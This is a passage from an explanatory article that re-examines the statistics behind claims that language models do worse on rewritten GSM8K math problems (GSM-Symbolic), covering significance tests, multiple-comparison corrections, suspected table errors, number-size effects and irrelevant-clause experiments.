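and the p-value is far below 0.001. But the 88% comes from only 100 questions. Generating more variants would push t up without adding any information about the originals, just as extra resamples did in the t-tests on bootstrap accuracies. The same test also makes o1-mini's 1.5-point improvement on the variants highly significant (t = 6.7).

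A fairer calculation treats the original questions as a 51st set, with the same random variation as the other 50. The 5.9-point gap is then 1.7 standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.09.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) instead used Fisher's exact test, with the null hypothesis that each model's true accuracy is the same on the original questions and the variants. At an alpha of 0.05, three models did significantly worse on the variants (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2) and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. For the other 21, including Phi-3.5-mini, the difference was not significant.

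Fisher's test treats the originals and the variants as unrelated questions, although every variant shares a template with an original, so it loses the advantage of pairing. Ivanova and colleagues could not use a paired test because GSM-Symbolic reported only total scores.

They also tested whether models in general do worse on the variants. Because related models tend to behave alike, they chose one instruction-tuned model per family, making one set of seven from the largest versions and another set of seven from the smallest. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave a two-sided p-value of 0.047 for the largest versions and 0.078 for the smallest.

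These two results differ less than they seem to. The accuracy of seven models can rise or fall in 2⁷ = 128 ways, so the p-value can take only a few values. It is 6/128 = 0.047 if the ranks of the models that improved add up to 2, and 10/128 = 0.078 if they add up to 3. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/128, or 0.016, however large the drops are, so a test on seven models can't produce a significant result at an alpha of 0.01.

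### What counts as surprising variation

Mirzadeh and colleagues also thought it remarkable that scores varied so much between the 50 sets. Gemma2-9b's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. Ivanova and colleagues replied that such variation is normal for sets of 100 questions. If each answer independently had a 79.1% chance of being correct, the standard deviation would be 4.1 points, and the best and worst of 50 scores would typically be about 18 points apart. The observed standard deviation was only 3.0 points, presumably because the sets share their templates.

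The coin-toss formula also explains why scores varied more on harder versions of the problems, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had interpreted as a sign that pattern-matching was becoming more difficult. The variance p(1 − p) grows as accuracy falls towards 50%. When the problems had two extra clauses, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 88.0% and its standard deviation rose from 1.9 to 3.4 points. The formula predicts a rise from 2.2 to 3.2 points.

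In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their approach but accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues. They argue that a model that truly understands a problem would solve every version of it, so its score would be the same on all 50 sets. Under this different null hypothesis, a single wrong answer to a renamed version of a problem the model had solved is enough for rejection, and Gemma2-9b gave such answers. But a model that reasons well and occasionally slips would also fail this test. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that people make such mistakes too, though they consider them very rare on problems this simple. Rejecting perfect reasoning gives little evidence about whether a model is less accurate on variants than on originals, which is the claim most readers took from the paper.

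### Scores that appear twice

The results table in the original paper contains what look like copying errors. It lists seven pairs of models that consist of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, and in five of these pairs both models have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the variants. For three of the five, the scores on the originals are identical too. For Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b they are not, as this table shows alongside the results of a later rerun by Długosz and colleagues (all figures are percentages):

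| Model | Originals, 2024 | Variants, 2024 | Originals, rerun | Variants, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b | 50.0 | 25.6 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 33.0 | 25.6 | 31.0 | 22.8 |
| Llama3-8b | 61.0 | 74.6 | 55.0 | 47.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 77.0 | 69.9 |

In both pairs, the shared score is close to the instruction-tuned model's score in the rerun and far from the base model's. The 2024 table also lists Gemma-7b at 26.0% on a harder version with an extra clause, slightly above the 25.6% listed for the standard variants. Most likely, someone entered the instruction-tuned models' variant scores in the base models' rows.

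This affects the Fisher tests because Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b account for two of the four significant results. Gemma-7b's drop of 24.4 points, the largest in the study, shrank to 0.3 points in the rerun, and Llama3-8b's improvement became a drop of 7.6 points. Without those two results, two models did significantly worse on the variants and none did better. The signed-rank tests shouldn't have this problem because they used instruction-tuned models.

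The suspect rows also make the rerun look less consistent with the original study than it was. The differences between the two studies' estimates of the drop have a standard deviation of 8.3 points across all 20 models, but 4.2 points without Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from different model versions, since the original paper doesn't specify the exact versions.

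### From eight significant drops to one

Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the 25 models, all with downloadable weights and at most 27 billion parameters. The reruns gave them the individual answers they needed for their mixed logistic model and template bootstrap. Under the original prompt, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and eight of these drops were significant at 0.05 before correction for multiple comparisons.

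The first version of their paper, which used a single fit per model and a normal approximation, reported significant changes for half of the models. With the bootstrap, the changes for Llama3-8b-instruct (p = 0.078) and Gemma2-2b (p = 0.32) were no longer significant. The single fit for Gemma2-2b had failed to converge properly.

Accounting for the shared templates made a large difference. An ordinary unpaired z-test on the rerun's totals would find significant drops only for Phi-2 and Gemma2b, whereas the mixed model finds them for eight models. The simpler method, treating the originals as a 51st set, finds the same eight plus Llama3-8b-instruct.

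With 20 tests, the first Holm threshold is 0.05/20, or 0.0025:

| Model | Drop (points) | p-value | Holm threshold | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 20.3 | < 0.001 | 0.0025 | < 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7.6 | 0.013 | 0.0026 | 0.25 |
| Gemma2-9b | 7.9 | 0.024 | 0.0028 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 8.5 | 0.025 | 0.0029 | 0.43 |
| Llama3-8b | 7.6 | 0.026 | 0.0031 | 0.43 |
| Gemma2b | 7.0 | 0.030 | 0.0033 | 0.44 |
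| Mathstral-7b | 6.9 | 0.042 | 0.0036 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 8.2 | 0.043 | 0.0038 | 0.59 |

Phi-2 passes, but Phi-3.5-mini fails because its p-value of 0.013 is well above the threshold of 0.0026, and the procedure stops there. Only one of the 20 drops is therefore significant at a family-wise error rate of 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method also keeps only Phi-2 at a false discovery rate of 5%, but at 10% it would keep the first six models in the table.

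### Did the other 19 models really not get worse?

The tests could reliably detect only large drops, so one significant result out of 20 is not evidence that only Phi-2 was affected. Judging by the drops and their p-values, the standard error of a single model's drop is typically around 3.5 points. An uncorrected test then needs a true drop of about 10 points to reach 80% power, and a test at the first Holm threshold needs one of between 13 and 14 points. Phi-2's drop is the only one that large.

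Even without correction, the eight significant results don't separate the models that got worse from those that didn't. If every model had a true drop of 6 points, each test would have about 40% power, so about eight of the 20 would be significant. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate drop in nearly all of the models.

The opposite mistake is to treat the 19 drops as 19 independent pieces of evidence. A sign test on 19 drops out of 20 gives a p-value of 0.00004, but it assumes that the models' results are independent. The 20 models come from only four families (nine Gemma models, five Mistral, four Phi and two Llama). If each family counted once, four drops out of four would give p = 0.125.

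Clark's objection also applies here, because all the models answered the same 100 original problems, and sampling more families wouldn't change that. If those problems happened to have unusually convenient numbers, nearly every model would do worse on the variants, whether or not it had seen the originals in training.

A better summary is the average drop, which is 5.3 points, but its standard error depends on how strongly the models' drops are correlated. If r is the typical correlation between two models' drops, the standard error is roughly

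3.5 × √((1 + 19r) / 20)

If the models' drops were uncorrelated (r = 0), the standard error of the average drop would be 0.8 points, and the average drop would be almost seven standard errors from zero. The standard error would be 2.0 points with r = 0.3 (p about 0.01) and 3.5 points with r = 1 (p about 0.13). The average drop stays significant as long as r is below about 0.55. Estimating r requires the individual answers. Długosz and colleagues could use them to resample templates for all 20 models at once, recording the average drop each time. This would test the general claim more directly than 20 separate p-values.

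### Larger numbers

Even a real drop in accuracy wouldn't show why the variants are harder. They may be harder because they contain larger numbers. Ivanova and colleagues noticed this in GSM-Symbolic's example, a problem about a child's toys. The original has 62 toys in total, 14 of them bouncy balls, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it can't reproduce the original problem.

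To see how much this could matter, they measured how accurately two models added numbers of different lengths, then used the results to predict performance on the toy problem's three calculations. For Phi-3.5-mini, the predicted chance of getting all three right was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is not far below the model's overall 5.9-point drop. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. The calculation covers one template out of 100, so it shows that the explanation is possible but not how much of the drop it accounts for.

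Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that the variants have more three-digit answers, but argued that modern models handle such numbers easily. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. For a problem with three calculations, this difference would lower accuracy by less than 2 points, compared with the 7.9-point drop they reported for that model. Arithmetic errors therefore probably explain only a small part of the drop for a model that calculates this well.

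Długosz and colleagues examined all the whole numbers in the problem texts. The variants' numbers tend to be larger, and at the point where the two distributions differ most, the gap is 12 percentage points. They then added a measure of the size of the numbers in each problem to the mixed model, for the eight models with significant drops. An odds ratio below 1 means that a model does worse on the variants:

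| Model | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, controlling for number size | p-value, controlling for number size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.31 | < 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Gemma2-9b | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| Gemma2b | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| Mathstral-7b | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.13 |

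Once number size is controlled for, four of the eight drops are no longer significant. But as in the dispute over morphologically complex languages, a p-value that moves from below 0.05 to above it doesn't show that number size explains the drop. The change in the odds ratio is more informative. In log-odds, controlling for number size removes about half of the drop for Phi-3.5-mini and 40% for Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1, but only about a fifth for Gemma-7b-it, Gemma2b and Phi-2. Phi-2's drop is so large that it stays significant. For Gemma2-9b and Llama3-8b, the estimated drop gets slightly bigger.

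Larger numbers are therefore a substantial part of the explanation for two models and at most a minor part for the others. The measure is crude because it ignores fractions and the difficulty of particular operations, so a better one might explain more.

### What happened to Phi-2

Długosz and colleagues also gave the eight models four other prompts. Two asked for solutions in words, and two asked for a Python function, which software then ran, so the model didn't have to do the arithmetic itself. Phi-2 is the most interesting case because it was the only model whose drop survived Holm's method:

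| Prompt | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Drop (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0 | 39.7 | 20.3 | < 0.001 |
| Simple text | 45.0 | 37.0 | 8.0 | 0.021 |
| Structured text | 63.0 | 46.0 | 17.0 | < 0.001 |
| Simple code | 63.0 | 66.6 | −3.6 | 0.18 |
| Structured code | 66.0 | 63.8 | 2.2 | 0.46 |

The estimates for the original prompt and the structured code prompt differ significantly from each other, by about 2.6 standard errors in log-odds if they are treated as independent (p = 0.009). The contrast with the simple code prompt is even stronger. Phi-2 could apparently still work out which calculations a rewritten problem required, but made more mistakes when it had to carry them out. Długosz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and don't count such mistakes as failures of reasoning. So the strongest individual result in the rerun gives little support to the original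 paper's explanation.

The results for the other seven models are harder to interpret. None had a significant drop with the structured code prompt, and only Gemma2b had a clearly significant one with either text prompt. However, Długosz and colleagues had selected these models because their drops were significant under the original prompt, so regression to the mean would tend to shrink the drops under any new prompt. Testing all 20 models with all five prompts would avoid this problem.

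Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7b come closest to fitting the original explanation. Their accuracy dropped only with the original prompt, and number size didn't explain the drops, so Długosz and colleagues suggested that both models had reproduced patterns from their training data. Neither drop is statistically significant after Holm's correction, so their suggestion is a hypothesis to test on new problems.

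### Irrelevant clauses and newer models

The original paper's most striking result has much stronger statistical support. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave each problem an extra clause that was meant not to affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are slightly smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell from 96% on the original problems to 77.4% for o1-preview, from 95% to 63.1% for GPT-4o and from 85% to 18% for Phi-3-mini.

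In the reanalysis by Ivanova and colleagues, all 25 models did significantly worse with these clauses, and all 25 results would remain significant after Holm's correction. The signed-rank test gave p = 0.016 for both sets of seven models, the lowest value possible for a set of that size. The choice of test hardly matters here because most of the drops in accuracy are several times larger than their standard errors.

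The dispute over this result is about what the questions measure. A reader could reasonably think that a problem mentions five small kiwis because they should be left out of the total. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released these questions, so a rerun in 2026 had to create new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable clauses, but GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of them as truly irrelevant. One rejected clause mentioned that an item had been on sale at a different price the month before.

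On the full set of questions, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell about as sharply as in the original study. On the 117 accepted questions, it fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of these drops was significant. A test on 117 questions could easily miss a true drop of 3 or 4 points, but not a drop of 30 points. Claude Opus, a more lenient judge, accepted 36% of the clauses, and the drops on those questions weren't significant either. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from ambiguous wording, though the new clauses could differ from the original study's unreleased ones.

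When the rewritten problems contain no irrelevant clauses, the frontier models of 2026 solve nearly all of them. GPT-4o already scored 94.9% in 2024, almost the same as its 95% on the originals. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested 34 models on harder material, reworded high-school mathematics problems, and found a similar divide. The accuracy of smaller models fell by 9–11%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed comparatively stable.
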